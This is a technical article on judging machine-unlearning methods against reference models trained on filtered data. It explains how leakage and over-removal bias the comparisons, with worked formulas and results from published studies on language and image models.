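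The researchers then asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the free-form answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. According to the main text, models trained with token filtering were a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model, though a figure caption gives a ratio as low as a twentieth. The filtered models nearly always misused medical words, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They showed no major loss on ordinary non-medical instructions.

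Document filtering damaged the free answers less, although the models trained with it had also scored near chance on the two exams. Free answers can still reveal differences between models when multiple-choice scores are so close to chance that they show little. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a more general case for this format, in which a grader compares the model's own answer with a correct one. Multiple-choice questions mainly test whether a model can rank or check answers written by someone else. Models generally score lower when they have to produce the answer themselves.

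### Trying harder to find knowledge

A model that fails a plain question may still answer correctly when the tester prompts it differently. The simplest way is few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. An automatic search for prompts that bring out correct answers did not close the gap either. Filtering was especially effective against these methods on the cloze version of the test.

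Successful probes, which read information out of a model's internal activity, need careful interpretation. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models' activity distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered model's, but separated neurology from infectious disease much less well. They suggest that the models were telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which requires no medical knowledge. Wei and colleagues trained the genetic model Evo 2 further on viral sequences. Its prediction error on them fell sharply within 100 steps, but a probe for one trait of those viruses hardly improved. Prediction error and probing can therefore give different impressions of what a model has learned.

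Further training on unrelated text, in this case ordinary encyclopedia articles, left the filtered models' target scores unchanged, while models that had undergone circuit breaking quickly regained their lost scores. This is some of the best evidence that the filtered models were not merely concealing the knowledge. Training on the target itself is harder to interpret because it teaches new facts as well as reviving old ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of this training. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the released models and concluded that recovery speed also depends on how a model's weights are arranged, so it is not a pure measure of missing knowledge.

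All these methods give lower bounds. If the best of 20 prompts gets 31% of the answers right, a twenty-first might get 35%, and a better probe or training recipe might also find more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own attacks. When a method teaches the model the target knowledge, the result is still a lower bound on what somebody could make the model do, but it may well overstate what the model knew beforehand.

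### An order for the tests

A builder can run the quick tests first and stop if the model fails one that later tests depend on. O'Brien and colleagues have published both their question sets, so anyone working on the same subject can reuse them.

1. Test an unfiltered model made with the same recipe. If it scores near chance, the questions are too hard for models of this size, and a low score from the reference will mean nothing.
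2. Test the reference on permitted subjects, reporting the closest ones separately. A loss confined to neighbouring subjects suggests over-removal, while a loss everywhere suggests a weaker model whose target scores will be too low for the wrong reason.
3. Score the answer choices without the questions, in both formats. This measures how far clues and partial knowledge get the model, which may well be more than 25%. It also shows whether averaging over tokens favours answers of a particular length.
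4. Run the hardened multiple-choice and cloze tests. If both scores are clearly above the levels from step 3, some target facts have probably reached the model. If only the multiple-choice score is, elimination is the likelier cause.
5. Give the reference and the unfiltered model the same practice with the format, on filtered questions, and test both again. If the gap between them closes, the reference was bad at the test. If it stays, the reference lacks the knowledge.
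6. Ask for free answers about specific facts that nobody could guess. A correct one is a reason to search the kept text for its source.
7. Try solved examples, probes and further training on unrelated text. A large gain for the reference but not for the unfiltered model means that the earlier tests underestimated what the reference knows.
8. If the budget allows, train a second reference with a filter that catches different documents, and not merely a stricter threshold on the same keyword matches. A clear fall in the cloze score, with permitted subjects unharmed, would point to leakage in the first model. If the score doesn't move, inferred knowledge becomes the better explanation, though both filters may still have missed the same text.

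## Working out which way an imperfect reference biases a comparison

To judge an unlearned model, researchers subtract the reference model's score on the target test from the unlearned model's score. The difference is meant to measure the knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Any error in the reference's score shifts this difference by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a reference with too much target knowledge makes unlearning look better than it is.

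### The bias formula

Let $R^*$ be the score of the ideal reference, trained on perfectly filtered text, and $R$ the score of the reference that somebody actually built. Leakage raises the score by some amount $L$, and over-removal lowers it by some amount $D$:

$$R = R^* + L - D.$$

Two imaginary training runs give these amounts an exact meaning. Start with the ideal corpus, add the text that the filter missed, and train a model. $L$ is the rise in its score. Then take out the harmless text that the filter wrongly removed and train again. $D$ is the fall. If the tested model scores $T$, its measured gap is

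$$T - R = (T - R^*) - L + D.$$

Leakage shrinks the gap and over-removal widens it. Inferred knowledge has no term of its own because it is already part of $R^*$.

A gap of seven points means little without knowing how much there was to remove. Dividing by the distance between the reference and the original, unfiltered model, which scores $F$, gives a normalised score:

$$g = \frac{T-R}{F-R}.$$

A score of 0% means the tested model matches the reference, and 100% means unlearning achieved nothing. Suppose $F = 43$, $T = 37$ and $R^* = 30$.

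| Reference | $R$ | Measured gap | Normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 30 | 7 | 54% |
| 5 points of leakage | 35 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 points of over-removal | 27 | 10 | 63% |
| Both | 32 | 5 | 45% |

The share that unlearning removed is $1-g = (F-T)/(F-R)$. The reference affects only the denominator, which leakage shrinks, so each further point of leakage distorts the score more than the last. Five points of leakage lower the normalised score by 29 percentage points, while five points of over-removal would raise it by only 13. At seven points of leakage, the reference would score the same as the tested model and unlearning would look complete.

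A test that barely separates the original model from the reference is especially sensitive to errors in the reference, and normalising the scores does not fix this. With $F = 32$, $T = 31$ and $R^* = 30$, the true normalised score is 50%, but one point of leakage lowers it to 0% and one point of over-removal raises it to 67%. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether an evaluator could miss a deletion even when the developer had retrained without the data, and one of its plots shows little separation between the original and retrained models.

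### Which conclusions survive

A builder rarely knows $L$ and $D$ but may be able to set limits on them. Suppose the reference scores 32%, and leakage raised that score by at most 5 points while over-removal lowered it by at most 3. The ideal score, $R^* = R - L + D$, then lies between 27% and 35%. A tested model at 37% is above that range, so it probably retained some target knowledge. But its normalised score could be anywhere from 25% to 63%, so it is unclear whether unlearning removed most of the target knowledge or less than half.

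A finding of failure is therefore more reliable than a finding of success. If the tested model scores above the reference, leakage can't explain the gap, because leakage would have shrunk it. Only over-removal or chance could have produced a false gap. If the two models score the same, leakage could be hiding a real gap of up to $L$ points, so a finding of success is only as reliable as the upper bound on $L$.

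Comparisons between two unlearned models often don't depend on the reference. The difference $T_1 - T_2$ is the same whatever the reference scores, and so is the ratio of the shares removed, $(F-T_1)/(F-T_2)$. But a leaky reference can reverse a ranking by closeness to the reference. If two models score 33% and 29% and the ideal reference scores 30%, the model at 29% is closer. If leakage raises the reference to 35%, the model at 33% is closer.

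### A change of sign with real references

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released show how easily the choice of reference can change a verdict. On the hardened multiple-choice questions, their four main filtered models scored between 33.99% and 36.75%, and the unfiltered one scored 42.97%. Compared with the reference at 33.99%, an unlearned model that scored 36% would have a normalised score of 22%, meaning that about a fifth of the removable score remained. Compared with the reference at 36.75%, the same model would have a normalised score of −12%, which would imply that unlearning had removed more than the entire removable score.

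The reference at 36.75% may not leak more target knowledge than the one at 33.99%, because every score has a margin of error of about three points. Their order also reverses on the cloze questions, where the first scores 25.19% and the second 26.77%, so an unlearned model at 26% there would score above the first and below the second. One can say only that a model at 36% is close to both references.

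A model at 41% would be a clearer case. It would score 4 to 7 points above the four references, so the tester would find that it had kept some knowledge whichever reference they downloaded.

### What a score below the reference means

A model can score below the reference because of how it was unlearned or because the reference leaks, and the sign of the difference alone doesn't show which. If the reference is sound, removing the knowledge can only lower the score to the reference's level, so something else must have pushed it further down. The usual causes are suppression, in which the model has the knowledge but avoids the answers, and general damage. Either can look like especially thorough unlearning. If the reference leaks, however, a perfectly unlearned model will also score below it.

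O'Brien and colleagues' results contain an example of suppression. After circuit breaking, their unfiltered model scored below the filtered models on multiple choice, though not on cloze, even though the filtered models had never seen most of the material. Its quick recovery during further training on unrelated text suggests that it retained knowledge the multiple-choice score did not detect.

*Erased, but Not Gone* reports something similar for a membership inference attack, a method of guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used several unlearning methods to remove one class. The attack scored 81.1% on the original model and 26.3% on a model retrained without the class. The retrained model had seen none of those pictures, so 26.3% is the baseline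 for this attack. Two unlearning methods, Amnesiac and SSD, scored 4.2% and 4.9%. These models treat the forgotten pictures differently from a model that never saw them, even though papers usually report a lower score as better.

The researchers then trained the models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until they could recognise 90% of new ones. The three SSD models took 25 to 35 epochs. Seven of the ten retrained models took 44 to 48, so SSD had apparently left some information about the class in the models. The other three retrained models did not reach 90% within the time allowed, and neither did any of the three Amnesiac models. SSD and Amnesiac therefore behaved quite differently under further training, although their suspiciously low attack scores were nearly the same.

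When a model scores below its reference, a tester should use questions on permitted topics to check the model for general damage, then ask about the target in another format and try further training on unrelated text. If the model shows no general damage and neither of the other steps raises its score, leakage in the reference becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test counts how much target text a model needs before it reaches the level of an unfiltered model. More steps mean more ignorance, so the scale runs the opposite way from a test score. Leakage gives the reference a head start of $\ell$ steps, and over-removal costs it $d$ steps. If the ideal reference needs $N^*$ steps, the built one $N_R$ and the tested model $N_T$, the tested model's shortfall is

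$$N_R - N_T = (N^* - N_T) - \ell + d.$$

The biases point in the same directions as before. Leakage makes unlearning look better, and over-removal makes it look worse.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models. They trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology fell to that of the unfiltered model. Each training step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology. One model had been unlearned with RMU, another had been trained with gradient masking, and others were trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed neighbouring subjects.

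| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens | Relative to weak filter | Relative to strict filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million | 15% | 14% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 100% | 93% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 108% | 100% |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 108% | 100% |

The conclusion about RMU holds with either reference. If the weak filter leaked, the ideal reference would take more than 325 steps, and RMU would look even worse. RMU could match the ideal reference only if over-removal accounted for 275 of the weak filter's 325 steps, which is implausible for a filter that removed only articles labelled as biology.

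The conclusion about gradient masking depends on which filter supplies the reference. The masked model seems more ignorant than a model that never saw the biology articles if the reference is the weak filter, but exactly as ignorant if it is the strict one. The difference is only 25 steps, and all four counts are multiples of 25. The researchers may therefore have checked progress only every 25 steps, in which case the real difference could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 50.

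General weakness can also slow relearning. The masked model was somewhat worse than the filtered ones at predicting ordinary articles, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier, equally weak checkpoints of the filtered models. Later in training, the masked model's progress converged with that of the matched weak-filter checkpoint, so much of its apparent advantage over the weak filter probably came from general weakness. Removing too much text from a reference model's training data distorts the comparison in the same way, and matching the models on permitted text first would help there too.

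The number of relearning steps can also hide a loss of accuracy on other material. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, models that had undergone a method called SCRUB relearned the forgotten class in four or five epochs, but by then they got none of the other classes right. At the same point in their recovery, the retrained models' accuracy on the other classes was down to between 36% and 58%, and the SSD models' was still 79% or more. A relearning count should be reported with the model's score on permitted material at the moment of recovery, because a model that is losing its other abilities may otherwise be mistaken for one that retained the forgotten material.

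### Replacement text

Some differences between a reference and a tested model don't depend on the filter's accuracy. Shilov and colleagues trained all their models for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on other articles in place of the removed biology. They ended up better than the unfiltered model on culture, geography and history. An unlearned model starts from the unfiltered one, so it lacks this extra training.

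If the practice helps on the target test, for instance by improving the model's reading of the questions, it adds a term $S$ to the reference's score:

$$R = R^* + L - D + S.$$

Here $R^*$ is the score of an ideal reference trained without the replacement text. A positive $S$ has the same effect as leakage. With $F = 43$, $T = 37$ and $R^* = 30$, a one-point lift from the replacement text would lower the normalised score from 54% to 50%. $S$ can be negative if the replacement text consists of repeats of poor text. A builder could estimate $S$ by training two small models on the filtered corpus, one with the replacement text and one without.

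A perfect filter would not remove this difference, because we would still have to either change the content to match the amount of training or keep the content fixed and train for less time. Neither choice is wrong, but they define slightly different ideal references.

### Differences between runs

Chance differences between training runs add a further error. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, measured how much this matters for the tested model. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. They trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

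$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to unlearning.

Researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning, which takes much less computing. For UNSIR, a method that damages the weights with noise and then repairs them, the variance in accuracy on a forgotten class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model would give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten trained models would give 2.5. More unlearning runs on a single model cannot bring the error below 6.2, the square root of 38.6.

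Retrained classifiers varied less than this in most of the image experiments, but that is not very reassuring for language models. A classifier retrained without a class has little opportunity to predict that class, whereas a language model will guess on multiple-choice questions, and its guesses will differ between runs.

*Erased, but Not Gone* uses a population of retrained models as its reference instead of a single model. The researchers retrained ten classifiers with different seeds, measured how much they differed from one another, and counted an unlearned model as inconsistent with retraining only if it fell clearly outside that range. They also tested an eleventh retrained model as a control. It was consistent on five of six measures and inconclusive on the sixth, so the procedure doesn't always confirm consistency, even for a model that was retrained.

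More runs reduce only random error. References trained on the same filtered corpus all learn from the same text that the filter missed, so their average approaches $R^* + L - D$ rather than $R^*$. If the ideal score is 30%, leakage adds five points and $D$ is zero, a hundred runs will give a very precise estimate of 35%. A narrow range of scores among these references therefore does not show how well the filter worked.

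### Tests that use the reference as their yardstick

The TOFU benchmark of invented authors has a measure called forget quality, which compares the tested model's outputs on the forget questions with those of the retain model. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $G_T(x)$ be the share of the tested model's answers with a score of $x$ or less, and $G_R(x)$ the same share for the retain model. The test finds the largest distance between the two curves,

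$$\max_x \left|G_T(x) - G_R(x)\right|,$$

and turns it into a $p$-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this $p$-value, and a high one counts as good forgetting.

The absolute value removes the direction of the difference, so the test doesn't show whether a failing model has too much knowledge or too little. The meaning of a pass also depends on the number of questions. Removing 1% of TOFU's authors gives 40 forget questions, and the distance has to reach about 0.30 before $p$ falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, about 0.10 is enough. If leakage had moved the reference's curve by 0.15, a perfectly unlearned model would probably pass with 40 questions and fail with 400. Adding questions makes the test better at detecting differences, including those caused by errors in the reference.

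Lanyon and colleagues repeated the 1% version with a language model of about a billion parameters and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent (training a model to do worse on the forget set), results across seeds covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes. Forget quality measured on one trained model is therefore weak evidence, even with a clean reference. Retraining took only about ten minutes per model because TOFU starts from a pretrained model.

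Membership inference scores need a reference too, since even a model that never saw the data scores above zero. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, SCRUB's attack score was 40.2%, which gives a normalised score of

$$\frac{40.2 - 26.3}{81.1 - 26.3} \approx 25\%.$$

If near-copies of the forgotten pictures had stayed in the retrained model's data and raised its score to 35%, the result would have been 11%.

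*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of attack is the wrong test when the aim is to remove a subject. The attack may find no sign of the documents on the forget list even though the model still has the same knowledge from other documents. For the same reason, an attack on the documents that a filter removed can't rule out leakage in a reference model, because the model never trained on those documents and any leakage comes from the ones the filter missed.

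### Comparing what happens inside the models

Two models can give the same answers and still process the material differently, so several recent studies compare internal activity as well as outputs. These studies also show how much a conclusion can depend on having a reference. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured accuracy on it in three ways: from the model's ordinary output, with a linear probe of the last layer's activity, and by assigning each picture to the class whose average activity was nearest.

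| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Unlearned with an SVD method | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

A probe could identify the class from the retrained model's internal activity 77% of the time, even though the model had never seen that class. Evidently, learning about cats, lorries and other classes was enough to make an unfamiliar one distinguishable. All four methods would seem to have failed if a model without the knowledge were expected to score 0%, but only SalUn clearly fails on both internal measures when compared with the retrained model. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the retrained model on the probe and above it on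 the nearest-average measure, so the sign of the gap depends on which measure is used.

The normalised score can even fail when $R$ exceeds $F$. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe recognised the removed class 85.2% of the time in the retrained model and only 75.0% in the original. $F - R$ is then negative, so the formula would give an unchanged model a score of 100% and rate a model with even lower probe accuracy as worse. Removing ten classes instead of one restored the usual order, with probe accuracies of 60.9% for the retrained model and 75.9% for the original. It's worth checking that $F$ is well above $R$ before dividing by the difference.

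Other studies measure how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, using centred kernel alignment. If each row of $X$ holds one model's activity for an input, and each row of $Y$ holds the other's, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

$XX^\top$ contains the similarity between one model's representations of every pair of inputs, so the measure compares which inputs the two models represent as similar. A value of 1 means complete agreement.

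*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) compared models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures, after removing 100 random classes. Every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model, and ranking the methods by similarity gave a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Part of this similarity is expected, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while a retrained model starts from random ones. High similarity to the original therefore doesn't prove that knowledge remains.

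Comparing retrained models with one another gives a fairer target. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a held-out retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the other retrained models on the forgotten class, so no method should be expected to score much above that. The original model scored 0.58. SSD, which had looked better than retraining when tested with the membership attack, scored 0.60, about a tenth of the way from the original to the retrained level. The best method, POUR-D, scored 0.63. A leaky reference would probably be more like the original model and so reduce these gaps, but closing them would take a lot of leakage.

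### Whether there is one right reference

All of this assumes that $R^*$ exists and has one value, but the right reference depends on whether the aim is to remove the influence of particular documents or the whole subject. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

A filter that misses some target text still produces a proper reference for untraining the text it caught. The error is using that reference to judge whether the whole subject has been removed. A court asking whether a company has undone the influence of the files the filter caught could use the leaky reference as it is. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some abilities don't come from any particular set of training examples. A network learns to detect edges from nearly every picture it sees, so there is no set of pictures to leave out when training a reference model for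 unlearning edge detection.

The reference model's starting weights also matter. In their image experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a warm start, meaning they continued training the original model on the retained data instead of starting again from random weights. This keeps the reference close to the tested model and reduces random variation between runs, but the reference inherits weights already trained on the forget set. When Gao and colleagues continued training on the retained CIFAR-10 data, the model still recognised 47.7% of the forgotten class, compared with 0% after retraining from scratch. Zhao and colleagues' networks may have retained much less of what they learned from the forget set. Even so, a warm start causes leakage that no corpus filter can fix, so the resulting model isn't knowledge-free.

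A model's training history can also prevent some unlearning methods from matching a retrained model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent. They proved that when two linear models are trained on the same datasets in opposite orders and then undergo identical unlearning, their predictions eventually move apart exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Once the average squared distance between the two models' predictions exceeds $4\varepsilon$, they can't both be within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model.

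They found the same kind of divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and varied the position of that stage before trying to unlearn the refusals. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 5.3 to 7.9 when the refusal stage came earlier, but by only 0.18 when it came last. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

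The proof doesn't cover methods that also train on retained text, such as circuit breaking. For the methods it does cover, a gap between the tested model and the reference may reflect the order of training as much as the quality of the unlearning. A reference for a model trained in stages should go through the same stages in the same order, with the target text filtered out of each. Otherwise the gap $T - R$ includes a difference in training history that neither $L$ nor $D$ describes.

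## Reducing the bias: several references, planted facts and parameter isolation

No filter brings both leakage and over-removal to zero, so some bias will remain in any single reference model. Builders can limit it by training more references, by testing on facts they invented, or by changing the training so that text the filter missed does less harm. All three methods require extra compute, and each fails under conditions that a builder can partly check for.

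### A lax and a strict reference

A lax filter removes only text that is clearly about the target, while a strict one removes anything suspicious. A builder can train a reference with each and report only the conclusions that hold against both. By the bias formula, each score differs from the ideal by leakage minus over-removal, $L - D$. The ideal score therefore lies between the two if

$$L_{\text{lax}} \ge D_{\text{lax}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{strict}} \ge L_{\text{strict}}.$$

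For example, among the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, the one filtered with a lenient classifier scored 29.37% on the cloze test, the one filtered by keywords alone scored 24.44%, and the unfiltered one scored 36.34%. Suppose an unlearned model scores 34%. Its normalised score, on which 100% means that unlearning achieved nothing, is 66% against the lenient-classifier reference and 80% against the keyword reference. Unlearning removed at most about a third of the removable score, whichever reference we use. If the unlearned model scored 27%, it would fall between the two references, and we couldn't tell whether unlearning had removed all the knowledge. Each score also has a margin of error of almost three points, so we should draw a conclusion only when a model scores clearly outside the range between the references.

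O'Brien and colleagues' "strong" and "weak" filters would make a poor bracket. They designed both to remove too much text rather than too little, and the filters differ only in the annealing phase, the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens. The model with the weak filter even scored slightly lower on multiple choice than the one with the strong filter.

A shared blind spot is more serious because it can put both references on the same side of the ideal. Suppose the ideal score is 30%, and neither filter detects target text in Spanish. Leakage adds six points to the lax reference's score, bringing it to 36%. It adds four points to the strict reference's score, nearly all from Spanish text, and over-removal subtracts one, so the strict reference scores 33%. An unlearned model that scores 33% would seem to have lost all the target knowledge, although it is three points above the ideal.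 A finding that unlearning failed would still be reliable, as it is with any single leaky reference.

All of O'Brien and colleagues' filters start from the same keyword list, so a bracket made from their models has this weakness. The second filter has to use different evidence, such as a translated word list or the documents' source websites, because lowering a threshold cannot fix the problem. The strict Wikipedia filter that Shilov and colleagues used is a partial solution, since it also catches biology in articles on neighbouring subjects. But it uses the same topic classifier as their weak filter, so both would miss biology in an article that the classifier labels as history.

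Both references can also score too low if even the lax filter removes a lot of harmless text. An unlearned model might then appear to have kept knowledge when it had not. A reasonable check is to compare the lax reference with an unfiltered model on neighbouring permitted subjects. If they score about the same, the lax filter probably removed little harmless text.

### Extrapolating to zero exposure

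A series of references also makes it possible to estimate what the score would be without leakage. The procedure follows from Shilov and colleagues' exposure curve, but they did not use the curve to correct a reference's score, so this correction is untested.

Suppose a random audit finds that a filter missed 2% of the target text. The builder trains one reference model on the filtered corpus and two more on copies with some of the removed text put back, bringing the total to 5% of all target text in one copy and 20% in the other. The restored text takes the place of an equal amount of replacement text, so all three models get the same amount of training. The scores below are invented.

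| Target text in the corpus | Of which restored on purpose | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 3% | 33.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 36.1% |

A straight line fitted to these points reaches zero exposure at about 32.2%, which would mean that the missed text had no effect. But a straight line ignores the steep start of most learning curves. A logarithmic curve allows for it:

$$S(e) = S_0 + B\ln\!\left(1+\frac{e}{c}\right),$$

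where $e$ is the exposure in per cent, $S_0$ is the score at zero exposure, and $B$ and $c$ control how fast the score rises. Three scores are just enough to determine the three unknowns, and they give an $S_0$ of about 30%. An unlearned model at 32% would match the original reference but score two points above the corrected one.

The estimate is fragile. If the reference at 2% exposure had scored half a point higher, $S_0$ would be about 32%, and if it had scored half a point lower, no curve of this form would fit. Chance can easily move a score by more than that on a test with a thousand questions. A builder would need more than three exposures, repeated training runs and a finer measure than the number of correct answers, such as the average probability the model gives to them. It would also help to report the straight-line estimate next to the curve's, since the difference shows how much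 the result depends on which is fitted.

Errors in the audit also change the estimate of $S_0$. If the filter really missed 2.5% of the target text, the exposures are 2.5%, 5.5% and 20.5%, and the same scores give an $S_0$ of about 28.4%. If it missed 1.5%, they give 30.8%.

An equally awkward problem is that the restored text comes from what the filter caught. With a keyword filter, that text will be full of technical terms, while the missed text is more likely to consist of translations, loose explanations and fragments of longer documents. A thousand tokens of vague remarks may teach a model less than a thousand tokens from a textbook. The curve would then overestimate how much the missed text taught the model and put $S_0$ too low. If the filter missed a clear beginner's guide with no jargon, the effect could be the opposite.

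The builder can reduce this mismatch by adding more copies of the missed documents that an audit found, or by translating and rewording some of the removed ones. This helps only with the kinds of missed text that somebody has already discovered. Because all three models lack the same wrongly removed documents, extrapolation corrects only for leakage, so $S_0$ estimates $R^* - D$, the ideal score minus the loss from over-removal.

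### Facts that no model could have read

Invented facts remove the need to estimate leakage. The builder writes texts about people and events that don't exist, adds them to the training data of the model that will later undergo unlearning, and leaves them out of the reference model's data. If the names are distinctive and nobody put the texts online before the corpus was collected, the reference model can't have learned these facts from text the filter missed, so its score on them comes only from guessing.

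Bordt and Pawelczyk show a practical way to do this. They ran ten experiments in a single training run, changing only 1.8% of the training tokens in total. They then compared the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model with one that had the same architecture and starting weights and, apart from the insertions, saw the same batches of text in the same order. Using such a pair avoids most of the random variation and differences in training history that complicate comparisons with other references.

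One experiment measured how much text it takes to teach a model an invented fact. The researchers took four texts about fictitious subjects, including a past government of Mars, and had a language model paraphrase each of them 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked how much probability the model being trained gave to the correct answers to a set of questions. The program doubled the number of paraphrases it inserted if the probability was below a planned level, and halved it if the probability was above. The researchers later limited the size of these changes because they caused spikes. By the end they had inserted 26 million tokens, 0.012% of the training data, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly.

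A starting point of 25% is low for an unlearning test because it leaves little to remove. More insertions or a larger model should raise it. In the same study, among models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters trained on the same insertions, the smaller ones answered fewer of the questions.

Running many experiments at once is safe only if they don't affect one another. To check this beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and, for each experiment in turn, trained it a little further, with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the text. Each time, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. The check did detect interference between ordinary benchmarks, where training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects among their own experiments, although the check didn't suit the one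 on deleted passages. The insertions also had little effect on the model as a whole, which scored 55.15% on held-out benchmark questions, against 55.51% for the comparison model.

They advise caution when two experiments aim at similar behaviour. This matters for a reference model because the planted facts should resemble the target, so they might affect the model's answers to real target questions. A builder could keep the planted facts out of the main reference and use a separate pair of smaller models for them.

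A crossover design would suit such a pair of models. The builder divides the invented facts at random into sets A and B, plants A in one model and B in the other, and applies the same unlearning method to both. Each model serves as the reference for the facts it never saw. If the facts in set A happen to be easy to guess, the model that never saw them will score high on them.

The released models contain material for a related test. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted articles from MUSE-News, an unlearning benchmark, once, 10 times or 100 times, and left one part of the benchmark out. They published no results for this experiment, but anyone can try an unlearning method on the model and compare it with its twin. However, the twin's training data is more likely to contain real news than facts about an invented Martian government, because ordinary web pages may report the same events.

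Planted facts don't address the most difficult part of the problem, which is that a model can infer a good deal of a real subject, such as virology, from permitted text on general biology. An invented fact, such as who governed Mars, can't be inferred this way. It also has a clear boundary and few connections to other knowledge, so an unlearning method might remove it cleanly and still fail on a real subject. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that paraphrases by a language model may be less informative than natural texts. Suppose an unlearned model keeps 40% of its score on planted facts but seems to keep only 10% on the real target. Leakage in the reference could explain the gap, but the real knowledge could also be easier to remove. The result would justify another search of the corpus but not a numerical correction.

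### Confining the target to weights that can be deleted

In all the methods so far, the model learns from text the filter missed as it would from any other text. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed from an earlier method called gradient routing, directs most of that learning into a small set of weights and deletes them after training.

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the target. In the 64-million-parameter model, this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each word separately.
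2. Sort the training text into three groups: text labelled as target, text that is almost certainly harmless, and everything else.
3. On target text, let the whole network make its predictions, but set the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. (A gradient tells the training program how to adjust a weight.) Only the reserved weights then learn from this text.
4. On text that is almost certainly harmless, switch the reserved weights off, so that the ordinary weights learn to work without them.
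5. On everything else, train all the weights normally.
6. When training is over, set the reserved weights to zero.

Target text that the labels missed should end up in the unsorted group, where it can change any weight. Shilov and colleagues expected the reserved weights to take up most of it, an effect they call absorption. Those weights have already been trained on the labelled target text, so they respond strongly to similar text and receive much of the adjustment. Measurements of the gradients partly support this. Unlabelled target text changed the reserved weights much more than harmless text did, but both changed the ordinary weights by roughly similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of the adjustments matters as well as their size.

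Absorption explains why the 144 million unlabelled tokens in the Spanish test taught the finished model only as much as 965,000 would normally, a ratio of

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Filtering would have needed a recall of about 99.87% to keep exposure equally low. The ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed at most 40% of the Spanish, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

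This result depends on a clean harmless group. A target document placed there by mistake trains only the ordinary weights, because the reserved ones are switched off. In the Spanish test, the researchers knew the language of every story, so they could keep the group free of errors. In a real project, a builder should put a document in the harmless group only with strong evidence that it is harmless, and leave doubtful ones unsorted.

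The missed stories were also a random sample of the Spanish text, so they closely resembled the stories that had trained the reserved weights. Real filters miss particular kinds of text. If the labels never cover Spanish chess manuals, the reserved weights may learn too little from English chess manuals to absorb the Spanish ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes this difference and uses monitors with systematic blind spots instead of random errors. It applies gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it does so to remove unwanted behaviour, and it adds new weights to an already trained model. It therefore can't show whether absorption would protect a reference model trained from scratch.

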